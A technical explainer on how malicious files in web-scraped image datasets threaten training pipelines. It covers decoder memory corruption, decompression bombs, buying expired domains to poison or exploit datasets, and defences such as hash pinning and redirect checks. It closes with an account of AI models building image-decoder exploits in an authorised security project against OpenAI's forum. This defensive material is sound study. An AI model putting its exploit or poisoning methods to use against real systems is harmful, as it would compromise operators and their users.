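# Malicious files in web-scraped image datasets: file-format exploits, content validation and quarantine for training pipelines

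## How web images become training data

A web-scraped image dataset is a collection of images, usually paired with captions, that software has gathered from public websites. Developers use these datasets to train text-to-image generators and models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. The largest open datasets contain billions of images. The files come from servers that strangers control, and no person looks at them before a computer opens them.

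Security problems can start when a pipeline opens the images it has downloaded. An image file contains compressed data and the information needed to rebuild the pixels, such as the width and height, the colour format and the tables for undoing the compression. A decoder is the software that uses this information to produce an array of pixels. Given a PNG, for example, it reads the dimensions from the header, sets aside memory for the picture, works through a series of labelled chunks, each with its own stated length, and expands the compressed ones into that memory.

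Whoever makes the file chooses all of those numbers, and they need not agree with one another. A crafted file is one that an attacker builds to make the software that reads it misbehave. Most of the common decoders are written in C or C++ for speed, and neither language by default stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it set aside. This fault, called memory corruption, often only crashes the program, but an attacker can sometimes use it for remote code execution, which means running commands on a machine without having an account there. A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous amount of data, and it works even if the decoder has no fault.

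### From a web page to a shard

The non-profit research organisation LAION built the best-known open collections. For example, a photograph of a dog might appear on a blog page that Common Crawl, another non-profit, copies in one of its regular sweeps of the web. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how LAION's programs then searched Common Crawl's metadata files for HTML image tags with alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture. The tag supplied the picture's address, and the alt text became its caption. A worker program downloaded the photograph and discarded it if the file was smaller than 5 KB or the caption was shorter than five characters. CLIP then scored the similarity between each remaining picture and its caption, and LAION discarded pairs that scored below 0.3.

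CLIP works on pixels, so applying this filter required decoding the original file. The workers ran on rented cloud machines and on computers belonging to members of a Reddit community. Schuhmann says friends and relatives also helped, without knowing what they were contributing to.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) released a table of about 5.8 billion rows, each with a picture's web address, caption, width and height and a few scores, but not the picture itself. In the paper's datasheet, the team states that it did not save the raw data and cannot guarantee that the linked pictures will continue to exist. LAION has since removed links to suspected child sexual abuse material and issued a successor, Re-LAION-5B, which is also a list of links, with 5,526,641,167 entries.

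Anyone who wants to train on the collection therefore has to download each picture again, perhaps years after the CLIP filter ran, from whoever controls its address by then. Domains expire and other people buy them, and the same address may return a different file.

For this second download, LAION recommends img2dataset, a free tool that Romain Beaumont published in 2021 and that LAION's *Open by default* page still offers. According to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, ten machines used it to download 5.8 billion LAION-5B images in 7 days, at about 9,500 a second, and stored 240 TB. The same page lists an average download size of roughly 130 KB, so something like 750 TB must have crossed the network.

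By default, img2dataset decodes each downloaded image to pixels, shrinks it to fit a 256-by-256-pixel square, fills the rest of the square with a white border, and writes the result to a new JPEG. Decoding an image and writing its pixels to a new file is called re-encoding. The tool also reads the image's EXIF data, metadata in which cameras record details such as the model, the time and sometimes the place. It computes a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, from the original file rather than the new JPEG. An operator can use the hash to trace a stored picture back to the exact bytes downloaded, but img2dataset compares it with an expected value only if the operator turns that check on.

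Finally, the tool packs up to 10,000 images into a tar archive called a shard, with a text file for each image's caption and a JSON file for its metadata. Operators store and load the dataset in shards. LAION-400M, the 2021 predecessor of LAION-5B, had 41,455 shards. During training, a program called the loader opens the shards, decodes every JPEG again and feeds the pixels to the model.

Bytes from outside meet a parser, meaning any software that interprets structured data, at more places along this route than the two obvious decodes:

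| Step | What software parses | Who determined the bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the crawl | Page metadata, image tags, alt text | Website owners |
| CLIP filtering by the dataset's makers | The original image | Website owners |
| Opening the URL list | A table file in Parquet format | The dataset's publisher, with text from website owners inside |
| Downloading | DNS answers, HTTP headers and body | Whoever controls the address and its server that day |
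| Decoding before the resize | The original image | The same party |
| Reading EXIF | Metadata inside the original image | The same party |
| Opening a shard | Tar archive, captions, JSON | img2dataset, with outside text inside |
| Decoding in the loader | The image in the shard | img2dataset by default; the outside party if the original was kept |

When img2dataset re-encodes an image, it stores a new JPEG in the shard but by default copies the original's EXIF data into the accompanying JSON file. Text that a stranger wrote can therefore still reach any program that later reads the metadata.

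The bottom row of the table depends on settings. The option `disable_all_reencoding` stores every file exactly as downloaded and, according to the documentation, "will not even check if the image is valid". The PyPI page recommends it for benchmarks and for operators who will process the files with another program. This can be a sensible design if operators do run such a program and it treats the files as hostile. Until that program runs, the shards contain raw downloads with names ending in .jpg.

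With the `skip_reencode` option, img2dataset re-encodes a picture only if it has to resize it. The tool's cluster tutorial combines this option with another that resizes only pictures larger than the target, which the tutorial sets at 384 pixels. A smaller picture can therefore enter the shard with its original bytes, so the sender can avoid re-encoding by choosing the picture's size.

img2dataset also sets no maximum image area by default. According to the documentation of Bun, a JavaScript runtime with its own image functions, a 32 KiB PNG can decode to 1 GiB of pixels, about 32,000 times its size, and the decoder may need up to 5 GiB if the image is a single very wide row. Bun checks the dimensions against a limit after reading the header and before allocating memory for the pixels. An area limit applied only after decoding can keep oversized images out of the dataset, but it doesn't protect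 the machine's memory. Operators can set `max_image_area` in img2dataset, but PyPI describes it as a way to filter the dataset, so they would need to test when it takes effect before relying on it to limit memory use.

### Where the decoder runs

Ecosyste.ms' *rom1504 / img2dataset* entry lists OpenCV, a large C++ library for computer vision, as a dependency, but not Pillow, the other common choice for opening images in Python. OpenCV therefore decodes the downloaded files, and it relies on other libraries for particular formats. In the GitHub bug report *libpng error*, a user was reading training images through OpenCV, and training kept stopping because of errors from libpng, the standard PNG library, which is written in C. Installing img2dataset in effect installs a decoder for each format that OpenCV supports, whether or not the corpus needs it. The dependencies also include a separate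 EXIF reader and pyarrow, which parses the URL list.

An attacker who takes over a decoder can reach whatever else its process can reach. (A process is a running program with its own memory; threads are parallel strands of work inside it that share that memory.) In img2dataset's design, each process starts many threads, each of which downloads one image at a time and passes it to the parent thread, which resizes it and writes the result to a tar file. This keeps every processor core busy with one resize while hundreds of downloads wait on slow servers. The design is good for throughput, but it puts decoding, internet access and write access to the output in one process, with no boundary between them.

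Storage credentials are often kept there too. The tool can write straight to cloud storage such as Amazon S3, and for storage that needs special settings, its PyPI page gives an example with the access key and secret key in a configuration file that the process reads. Managed clusters can grant access in other ways, but they still have to grant it. The setup notes in *Download LAION images with EMR*, a GitHub script for Amazon's cluster service, tell the operator to make sure that the cluster can reach both the URL list and the output location. An attacker who gains control through one crafted image can use the same permissions. If they cover the whole output location, the attacker can replace shards that other machines finished days earlier. Writing only to a local disk and moving the files later from another account exposes much less.

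Even an ordinary crash does more damage in this arrangement than it should. In *Segmentation fault when reading image*, a thread on OpenCV's forum, a user posted the trace of a Python program that had crashed. The operating system's memory routines had aborted it after detecting corruption in the heap, the area from which programs draw working memory. Python cannot catch such an abort the way it catches an ordinary error and move on to the next picture. In img2dataset, the abort would stop the whole process, interrupting its downloads and leaving its current shard unfinished.

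### Three questions about every file

Defences against bad files address three different questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

1. Can the file harm the machine that reads it?
2. Is it the expected file, in the format that its name or label states?
3. Can its picture harm the model?

A file can fail on any one of these and pass on the others. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Handling decoding errors such as UnidentifiedImageError*, a user traced decoding failures to a few records that contained the HTML of a website's "404 not found" page instead of an image. These files had the wrong content and format, but they didn't threaten anyone's machine. Bun's 32 KiB PNG is a genuine PNG that any format check ought to accept, but opening it takes a gigabyte of memory. A valid JPEG of a dog with the caption "cat" endangers no decoder, but thousands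 like it could teach a model to call dogs cats. Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to change what the trained model does, and inspecting a file's structure won't reveal it.

LAION's CLIP filter measures only how well an image matches its caption. It cannot protect the decoder from a malicious file, because the image must be decoded before it can be scored. A high score also doesn't show that the file is safe, since a crafted file can contain an ordinary picture of a dog with an accurate caption.

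Whether an image file harms a machine also depends on the software that decodes it. The PyTorch bug report *torchvisionioread image does not always fail gracefully*, which Lightrun republished, concerns PNG files, most of which stored 16 bits per colour value instead of the usual 8. Nothing suggests that anyone made these files to cause harm. OpenCV and Pillow appeared to read them without trouble, but torchvision, PyTorch's own image library, crashed on them with memory errors. In one session it decoded a file correctly and then aborted on the same file a moment later. Decoding a file without error during collection is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, particularly if the training loader uses a different decoder.

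### What billions of downloads change

LAION says the addresses in LAION-5B cover millions of domains, which is too many to vet by hand. There are also too many images to check by eye. One person would need 184 years to view all 5.8 billion at one second each.

Scale also changes what "rare" means. Suppose that one file in a billion carries a working exploit for the decoder in use. Nobody has measured the true rate, and this one serves only for illustration. If each download carries that risk p independently, the probability that N downloads include at least one such file is

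1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

If one image in a billion is malicious, a research collection of 600,000 images has a 0.06% chance of containing at least one malicious file. The chance is about 34% for the 413 million samples of LAION-400M and about 99.7% for 5.8 billion downloads (1 − e^(−pN), with pN = 5.8). At a rate ten times lower, the chance for 5.8 billion downloads is still 44%. At the original rate, a pipeline downloading 9,500 images a second would receive its first malicious file after about 29 hours on average.

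The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that malicious files occur independently. An attacker who targets image collections would probably post many copies, and most of the time there may be no attacker at all. For the same average rate, this clustering makes an operator less likely to encounter any exploits, but more likely to receive many at once. The 99.7% figure is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that an operator at this scale cannot rely on malicious files being rare.

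A poisoner needs many images, because a single mislabelled picture among billions has almost no influence on the finished model. A filter that removes most of them may therefore weaken the attack until it fails. An exploit, however, can succeed with a single file. In the example above, a scanner that catches 99% of exploit files would cut the expected number from 5.8 to 0.058 and the chance of encountering at least one to under 6%. That protection would last only until the attacker posted a hundred times as many files or found out which ones the scanner misses. This is the main reason for limiting what a compromised decoder can reach, as well as trying to keep bad files away from it.

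Scale also helps the defender in two other ways. First, quick checks add little to the total processing time. At the img2dataset tutorial's figure of around 100 images per second per processor core, processing all of LAION-5B takes about 670 core-days, and an extra check of one millisecond per image would add about 67. Second, losing some good images does little harm. A rule that wrongly rejects one valid file in a thousand would remove 5.8 million images, or 0.1% of the corpus, and LAION-5B was itself selected from more than 50 billion images in Common Crawl. Schuhmann accepted many false alarms in LAION-400M's filter for illegal content because the supply of further samples was vast. An operator collecting training data can discard any file that looks odd and take the next one, whereas a web service that rejects a customer's photograph has to answer a complaint.

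## Choosing URLs and checking that the files are the expected ones

To get a crafted file into a training corpus, an attacker has to make the pipeline request it. Publishing a dataset as a list of URLs makes this easier, because anyone can see which addresses operators will request, often for years after the list is released. The attacker only has to control one of those addresses on the day an operator downloads from it.

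An attacker could break into a listed website or upload a file to an image host in the hope that a later crawl collects it. Buying a listed domain that its owner has let lapse takes much less skill. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) explains that under common endings such as .com, the owner can usually still renew a lapsed name for 30 to 45 days, followed by a 30-day redemption period and five days of pending deletion. After that anyone can register it. The new owner receives every request for the pictures that used to be there and can answer with any file.

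### Buying an address that is already on the list

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, first measured the risk that someone could buy expired domains that image datasets link to. They looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out names that speculators already held.

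The table shows five of the ten datasets. The last column is the share of images that an attacker could buy for $1,000, multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
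| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some of the first domains had expired before the last URLs were added. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

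This control is useful to an attacker only if people still download the listed pictures. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "404 Not Found". It counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on the team's domains, including at least one on each of the six, and if at least half of that address's requests were for listed pictures. In six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have altered. The true number was probably higher, because the count leaves out operators who split a download across machines with different IP addresses and those who download only a subset.

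Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used this method, by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, comparing how the pictures looked turned up one, now owned by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing exact bytes turned up two more candidates, but both still had their original owners. In LAION-400M they inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious.

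The search was designed to find poisoning, and it could easily have missed an exploit. LAION had not kept the original LAION-400M files, so the team compared CLIP embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a picture shows. A file that displayed the same picture but had a malformed header would have counted as unchanged.

The study dealt only with poisoning, and included an experiment in which the team trained a model on altered pictures. An attacker who controls a URL can also use it to deliver an exploit, which is easier than poisoning. One picture on one cheap domain may be enough, and the decoder opens it whatever its caption is. A poisoner also has to find URLs whose captions suit the attack, because buying a domain doesn't let them edit the captions in the list.

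More recent downloads show how quickly lists decay. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) covers an April 2025 download of 12.8 million URLs from CommonPool, a list whose makers had successfully fetched every picture by March 2023. Two years later, 21.4% of the downloads failed, more than half of them because the website was no longer available. In a crawl of the related DataComp list, documented up to 3 April 2026 in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), 2.9% of 371.8 million processed URLs (10.9 million) failed because the domain name was unknown. Not all of these domains are for sale, since an owner can, for example, delete a subdomain and keep the domain.

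Expired domains are also in demand for their existing visitors and search ranking. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count by Infoblox, a DNS services company, of roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of 2026. Infoblox estimates that one group alone has spent over $7 million on them. These buyers may never have heard of LAION, but if a domain is in a dataset's URL list, its buyer also receives the image requests.

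### Pinning each file to a hash

The most direct defence is to record exactly what each file was and refuse anything else. This is called hash pinning, and it has four steps:

1. When the dataset's makers first download a picture, they compute a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, from its bytes.
2. They publish the hash in the list beside the URL and caption.
3. An operator who later downloads the URL computes the hash of whatever arrives.
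4. If the two hashes differ, the operator deletes the file without opening it.

No practical way is known to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. Someone who buys the domain later can therefore remove the picture but cannot replace it with one that passes the hash check. Computing the hash requires no image software, so an operator can reject a substituted file before decoding it. Operators should confirm that their downloader compares the hashes before it decodes.

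After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the problem, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also wrote the hash-checking option in img2dataset. Published hashes help only if downloaders check them. Two older face datasets had hashes from early on, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

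Operators also need to know what a column of hashes was computed from. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of the URL and caption text, which can't be used to check whether the picture has changed. The img2dataset page on PyPI uses MD5 in its verification example, but it has long been possible to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker who supplied the original picture could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together, then swap them after the list came out. Using SHA-256 prevents this. The MD5 weakness doesn't help someone who buys a domain later, because they have to match a file that another person made.

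The main drawback of pinning is how many good pictures it throws away. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Pinning therefore keeps

1.1 million ÷ 3.3 million ≈ 33%

of the original set. It rejects 1.8 million files that are still online, or 62% of them. Most of these rejections are probably harmless changes, because websites routinely resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions. An operator who can start with a list three times as long as needed may accept the loss. One who wants to reproduce an earlier dataset for research probably can't.

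Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M provides, are computed from a picture's appearance and stay nearly the same after small changes such as resizing. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Like LAION's CLIP filter, perceptual hashes also fail against exploits, because the comparison runs only after decoding and a crafted file can contain the original picture.

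A matching SHA-256 hash proves only that the file is the one the dataset's makers downloaded. If that file was malicious, it will pass every operator's hash check. The COYO-700M result shows that this is a practical risk, because an attacker could have bought a domain during the year of collection and had a crafted file hashed with the rest. Files that pass the check therefore need the same careful decoding as any others.

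A dataset's makers can also distribute the pictures themselves, as *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does. Archived copies don't decay, and later buyers of the original domains can't change them. This suits public-domain pictures, but Carlini and colleagues considered it unrealistic for most large web datasets because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. An archive also preserves any crafted files that were in the first download.

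### Crawling without earlier hashes

An operator who collects new pictures from the web has no earlier version to compare them with, so the remaining checks are on the website and how its server behaves.

Checking a domain's age is a useful start. Muzammil and colleagues detect re-registered domains by comparing current registration records with old ones. If an old record shows an earlier creation date, the domain has lapsed and someone has registered it again. An operator can apply a similar rule to an old URL list by dropping every domain whose current registration began after the list was compiled. This will also discard a few domains whose owners let them lapse by accident and bought them back, but the loss matters little when pictures are plentiful. Registration dates are often more informative than owners' names, which registries and privacy services now usually hide.

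The check also takes less work than examining files. LAION-400M's 408 million pictures came from about 5.6 million domains, so one domain lookup covers 73 pictures on average.

Domain reputation lists offer limited help. In 32 days of 2025, Muzammil and colleagues observed 1.5 million domain re-registrations. Infoblox's customers looked up 66,000 of these domains, and the team identified more than 9,000 malicious ones. About 23,000 of the 66,000 were missing from the company's existing threat data and needed a fresh assessment. Gambling sites were the most common malicious type. The team judged websites by their pages, not their image files, so a clean verdict on a domain is weak evidence that a JPEG hosted there is safe.

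A good reputation also doesn't mean that the site's owner made the file. Large image hosts have old domains and excellent reputations, but anyone can upload the pictures they serve. Comment sections pose a similar risk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 scanned Common Crawl pages had public comments. That study concerned text, but if a comment form accepts pictures, a stranger could use it to place an image on a respected site.

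Operators also need limits on each download. The settings on PyPI's page include a 10-second timeout but no maximum number of bytes. A cap of 20 MB would be about 150 times the size of the average image and would exclude very few useful pictures. The downloader should count bytes as they arrive, since the server can state a false length at the start. It should limit the total download time as well as each wait for more data, because otherwise a server can hold a connection open for hours by sending one byte every few seconds.

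The byte limit has to cover decompressed data too. Web servers can compress a response for transfer, separately from any compression inside the image, and many download libraries decompress it automatically. A small response can therefore fill the machine's memory before an image decoder starts. Compressing JPEG and PNG files again saves almost nothing, so an image crawler can refuse responses that were compressed for transfer.

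A redirect tells the downloader to fetch another address. Websites use redirects for ordinary reasons, such as moving their pictures, but a hostile server can use one to reach private services. Download workers often run inside a company network or cloud account, where they can reach services that the public cannot. A worker redirected to one of these services makes the request on the attacker's behalf. On some cloud machines, for example, a local address provides temporary credentials to programs that request them. img2dataset would normally discard such a reply because it isn't an image, but if the operator has turned off re-encoding and validation, the reply could end up in a shard.

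The downloader should check the numeric IP address each time it connects, including after every redirect. Checking only the names in redirects is not enough, because attackers control the DNS answers for their own domains and can point an innocent-looking name at an internal address without a redirect. A firewall that blocks the workers from internal addresses, apart from the few they need for DNS and storage, gives the same protection even if the downloader has a bug. The img2dataset settings listed on PyPI include no rule for redirects, so its users will probably need the firewall.

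### Servers that treat crawlers differently

A server can send one file to a crawler and another to everyone else. img2dataset is easy to recognise because its default user-agent string is that of Firefox 72 on Ubuntu, a browser version from January 2020. Carlini and colleagues found that 77% of the traffic to their domains carried this string. An attacker could send a crafted file only in response to requests with that string, so a security researcher who opened the link in a browser would see the normal picture.

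Websites already treat crawlers differently from human visitors for innocent reasons. In the CommonPool download, 19.0% of the failures were permission refusals, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that some of the refused images opened normally when a person visited the address. Viewing a sample of links in a browser is therefore a poor way to audit a corpus, and the auditor has to examine the bytes the crawler received. Fetching a sample again from another network with a different user agent can expose some of these differences, although many mismatches will be harmless and a careful attacker may recognise both visits.

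Some servers report success but don't send the requested content. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines web pages that returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. Judged by that code alone, 274 pages appeared to have changed their content. For 217 of them (79%), the response was an error or parking page, a block on automated visitors or an incomplete page. Image lists have the same problem. *Theia* (2026) describes re-downloading a list of disaster photographs. Its downloader had to guard against partial files and HTML error pages with image names. It saved each download to a temporary file and gave it the final .jpg name only after the whole file had arrived. When an address failed permanently, the downloader replaced it with one of the 1.7 million still unused.

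Since 2025, some site owners have also sent harmful responses to AI crawlers on purpose, usually because the crawlers were overloading their servers. *A valid HTML zip bomb* (2025) presents a web page that is also a decompression bomb, designed to exhaust the memory of crawlers that collect text for language models. The owner of a small blog had used a similar defence against abusive bots for years. A bot would stop sending requests as soon as it received the bomb, and the owner assumed that it had crashed. By 2026, some bots were recognising the file and repeating their requests, according to the owner's follow-up post, *My Zip bomb strategy is not as effective as it used to be*. Sending 10 MB each time made the owner's server unresponsive.

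These bombs exploit the compression of web responses rather than an image format, so they threaten the downloader first. They also show that a crawler can receive hostile files even when nobody has targeted its operator. A site owner angry at AI companies in general may send the same response to an academic project.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, give some idea of how common such measures are. They searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that discussed or shared some action against AI. Zip bombs came up twice, compared with 953 mentions of tools that alter pictures to interfere with models trained on them. The researchers also traced the output of tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages, and of a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three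 such sources between January and June 2026. One tarpit page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models.

All of this was text and code, but tarpits could also waste an image crawler's time. When Zhang and colleagues ran a tarpit on their own machine, each request produced an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still waiting when the crawler reached its limit of 1,500 requests. A crawler therefore needs a limit for each site and should count all subdomains of a registered domain together. Slides hosted by the IETF, an internet standards body, suggest that some bots treat each subdomain as a separate website. The slides describe an experiment in attracting bots and list traffic counts of around 10 million for each of many subdomains of a single domain.

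### How common malicious images are

Carlini and colleagues looked for replaced pictures, Muzammil and colleagues classified websites, and Zhang and colleagues traced text and code. None of them counted image files built to attack a decoder, and their results don't show how many exploit files a large image corpus contains or whether a scraped image has ever compromised a training pipeline.

The lack of a known case would be more reassuring if pipelines kept the original files, but img2dataset doesn't by default. If a crafted file crashes the decoder, the failed job looks much like one caused by an innocent damaged file. If the exploit works, there may be no crash at all. The operator could download the file again from its URL, but by then the server may be sending a normal picture.

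A small audit can't settle the question either. Suppose that an auditor examines n randomly chosen files and finds no exploits. The highest rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of a million files finds no exploits, the true rate could still be three in a million, or about 17,400 exploit files among 5.8 billion. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, the auditor would have to examine three billion files. Even then, the result would apply only to exploits that the auditor's tools can recognise.

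Operators can collect better evidence of attacks by saving the original bytes of any file that crashes the decoder or exceeds its limits. These files are the most likely to contain an attack, and they take up little storage because they are a tiny part of the corpus.

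## How a crafted image can run code in a decoder

A file that crashes a decoder is sometimes a failed attempt to take control of it. Attackers who succeed mostly either corrupt the decoder's memory or supply a picture in a format that is really a programming language, so that displaying the picture runs the attacker's program.

### How a wrong size becomes memory corruption

Consider a toy decoder that opens an image file in four steps:

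1. From the file's header, it reads the width, the height and the number of channels, which are the colour values stored for each pixel.
2. It multiplies the three numbers to get the picture's size in bytes.
3. It sets aside a block of memory of that size, known as a buffer.
4. It decompresses the picture and writes it into the buffer one row at a time, until it has written as many rows as the header declares.

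A picture 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high with three channels needs 2,400,000 bytes, and the toy decoder handles it correctly. But suppose that the decoder stores the product as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps round and starts again from zero, like the odometer of an old car. An attacker's file declares a width of 32,768, a height of 32,769 and four channels:

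32,768 × 32,769 × 4 = 4,295,098,368

4,295,098,368 − 4,294,967,296 = 131,072

The decoder therefore sets aside 131,072 bytes for a picture that needs more than four billion. One row takes 32,768 × 4 = 131,072 bytes, so the first row fills the buffer exactly, and the decoder writes the second row into whatever memory comes after it.

If the file contains thousands of rows, the decoder soon reaches memory that does not belong to the program, and the operating system stops it. If the compressed data end earlier, the program may keep running with part of its memory overwritten. That memory often holds other working data, including the addresses of functions that the program will call later. Because the attacker chose the pixel values that overwrite this data, they can replace one of those addresses and make the program jump to different code, such as a standard library function that runs commands.

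The toy decoder's mistake is easy to fix by doing the multiplication in 64 bits. Limiting the image's dimensions also works if the decoder applies the limit before multiplying. With at most 16,384 pixels on each side and four one-byte channels, the product cannot exceed 2^30, which fits in 32 bits.

Real decoders still get this wrong. In February 2026 the maintainers of Pillow, the Python image library, fixed a flaw that let a crafted Photoshop file cause a write outside the buffer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990*, passed on the maintainers' explanation that the new code rejected negative positions for the rectangular tiles that make up a picture. According to Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) release notes, those checks did not allow for integer overflow, the same wrap-round as in the toy decoder, and the maintainers fixed the flaw again two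 months later.

Many overflows don't require enormous numbers, so a limit on dimensions does not stop them. PixelSmash, a flaw in the widely used audio and video library FFmpeg, depends only on rounding. SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability 'PixelSmash' could enable RCE via video file* gives the example of a frame 32 rows high. The video format stores colour at half the vertical resolution, so FFmpeg sets aside 16 rows for it. If the file divides the frame into slices of 31 rows and 1 row, the decoder halves each slice separately and rounds up, so it writes 16 + 1 = 17 rows of colour into space for 16.

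Pillow had a similar fault when making thumbnails. To save work, it has the JPEG library decode the picture at a half, a quarter or an eighth of its size, and sets aside a buffer for one row of the smaller picture. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package* explains that the JPEG library does not shrink lossless JPEGs, a rare variety. It therefore writes full-width rows into a buffer sized for reduced ones. A picture of ordinary dimensions can trigger this flaw.

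### Why an attacker also needs an address

An attacker who can overwrite a function's address still needs a useful address to put in its place. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), used by modern operating systems, makes such an address hard to find by putting a program's code and data at different addresses each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually just crashes the program.

In *PixelSmash* (2026), the security company JFrog reports that a flaw it found allows reliable remote code execution from a 50 KB video. According to SC Media, however, JFrog ran commands on its test server only with ASLR switched off, and Linux normally has it on. JFrog argued that a second flaw could reveal the addresses it needed, but it had not demonstrated this.

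An information leak is a flaw that reveals memory contents. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models, including models that accept images. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, Pillow raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text to the sender, including an address from the program's memory. This reduced the number of guesses needed to defeat ASLR from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leak with a memory overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder, which vLLM reached through OpenCV and FFmpeg, to run code on the server. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixes the leak.

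A crafted image can also expose data from memory. Several of Pillow's 2026 advisories concern TIFF files that make the decoder copy leftover data from memory into the pixels it returns. If a website shows the uploader a thumbnail of such a file, the uploader can read the data from its colours. The leak is much less useful against a training pipeline, because the attacker normally never sees the decoded image. But the pixels may still end up in a shard, and an operator who publishes the dataset would publish the leaked data too.

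### HEIF Heist

In September 2026 the security company Hacktron disclosed the year's largest known set of attacks through image decoders. It named them HEIF Heist, after the format in which iPhones commonly save photos. HEIF files usually have the extension .heic, and the newer web format AVIF uses the same kind of container. Many programs read these files with the C++ library libheif, which can pass the compressed image to another library, libde265.

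Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* lists code execution through images at Slack and in Meta's main products, and code execution in GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js. Few developers choose libheif directly; it comes with other image tools such as ImageMagick and libvips, with Linux packages and with ready-made container images. Where the researchers could not run code, they could sometimes read the server's memory, which may contain other users' data or passwords.

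The first target was Discourse, the software that OpenAI used for its help forum. Discourse normally checked images with a small library called FastImage, but FastImage could not read HEIF. Discourse therefore sent HEIF files to ImageMagick, which called the vulnerable decoder, libheif.

Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the team got from there to OpenAI's source-code repository in under 72 hours:

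1. The team began examining Discourse's image handling on 23 July. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, found that the installed version of libheif lacked some security fixes, which left it open to a memory overflow.
2. On 24 July, Opus 4.8 built an exploit that worked with ASLR switched off. Several further sessions failed to make it work with ASLR on.
3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. Within three hours the new model had produced a working exploit for a Mac, and by the next morning it had adapted this to Discourse's own setup.
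4. The model then got code running on a Discourse server that the team had rented for testing. The team used the resulting script to take over OpenAI's forum.
5. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system let the team use the forum to enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there. One belonged to an employee whose Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had access to the company's internal GitHub.

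To prove this without reading any code, the team had Codex open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change). OpenAI fixed the login flaw about 14 hours after the first report. An attacker could have got in through the image decoder, but most of the damage they could have done depended on what the forum server was connected to.

Press accounts agree with Hacktron on the outline but not on every detail. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, credits Opus 4.8 with finding the flaw and Opus 5 with turning it into an exploit, which matches Hacktron's account of the OpenAI attack. It does not mention GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Hacktron later used against companies whose systems it knew almost nothing about. TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that reaching an exploit took two months, but those two months covered Hacktron's whole project, in which three researchers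 spent less than $3,000 on AI models. The Discourse exploit took about two days.

It is also unclear whether anyone had warned users of the flaw. Hacktron says the libheif developers changed the faulty code in 2025 without labelling the change as a security fix or assigning a CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against published advisories and identified the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, made public in May 2026. Both accounts could be right if the CVE was assigned long after the change. Either way, Debian, the Linux system on which Discourse's software was based, was still supplying vulnerable versions in July.

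For later targets, Hacktron's AI agents usually needed one to three days to get from a first test image to running code. The researchers first uploaded test files to find out which version of libheif a server was running, then adapted the exploit to it. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. The image processors crashed repeatedly, but Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed.

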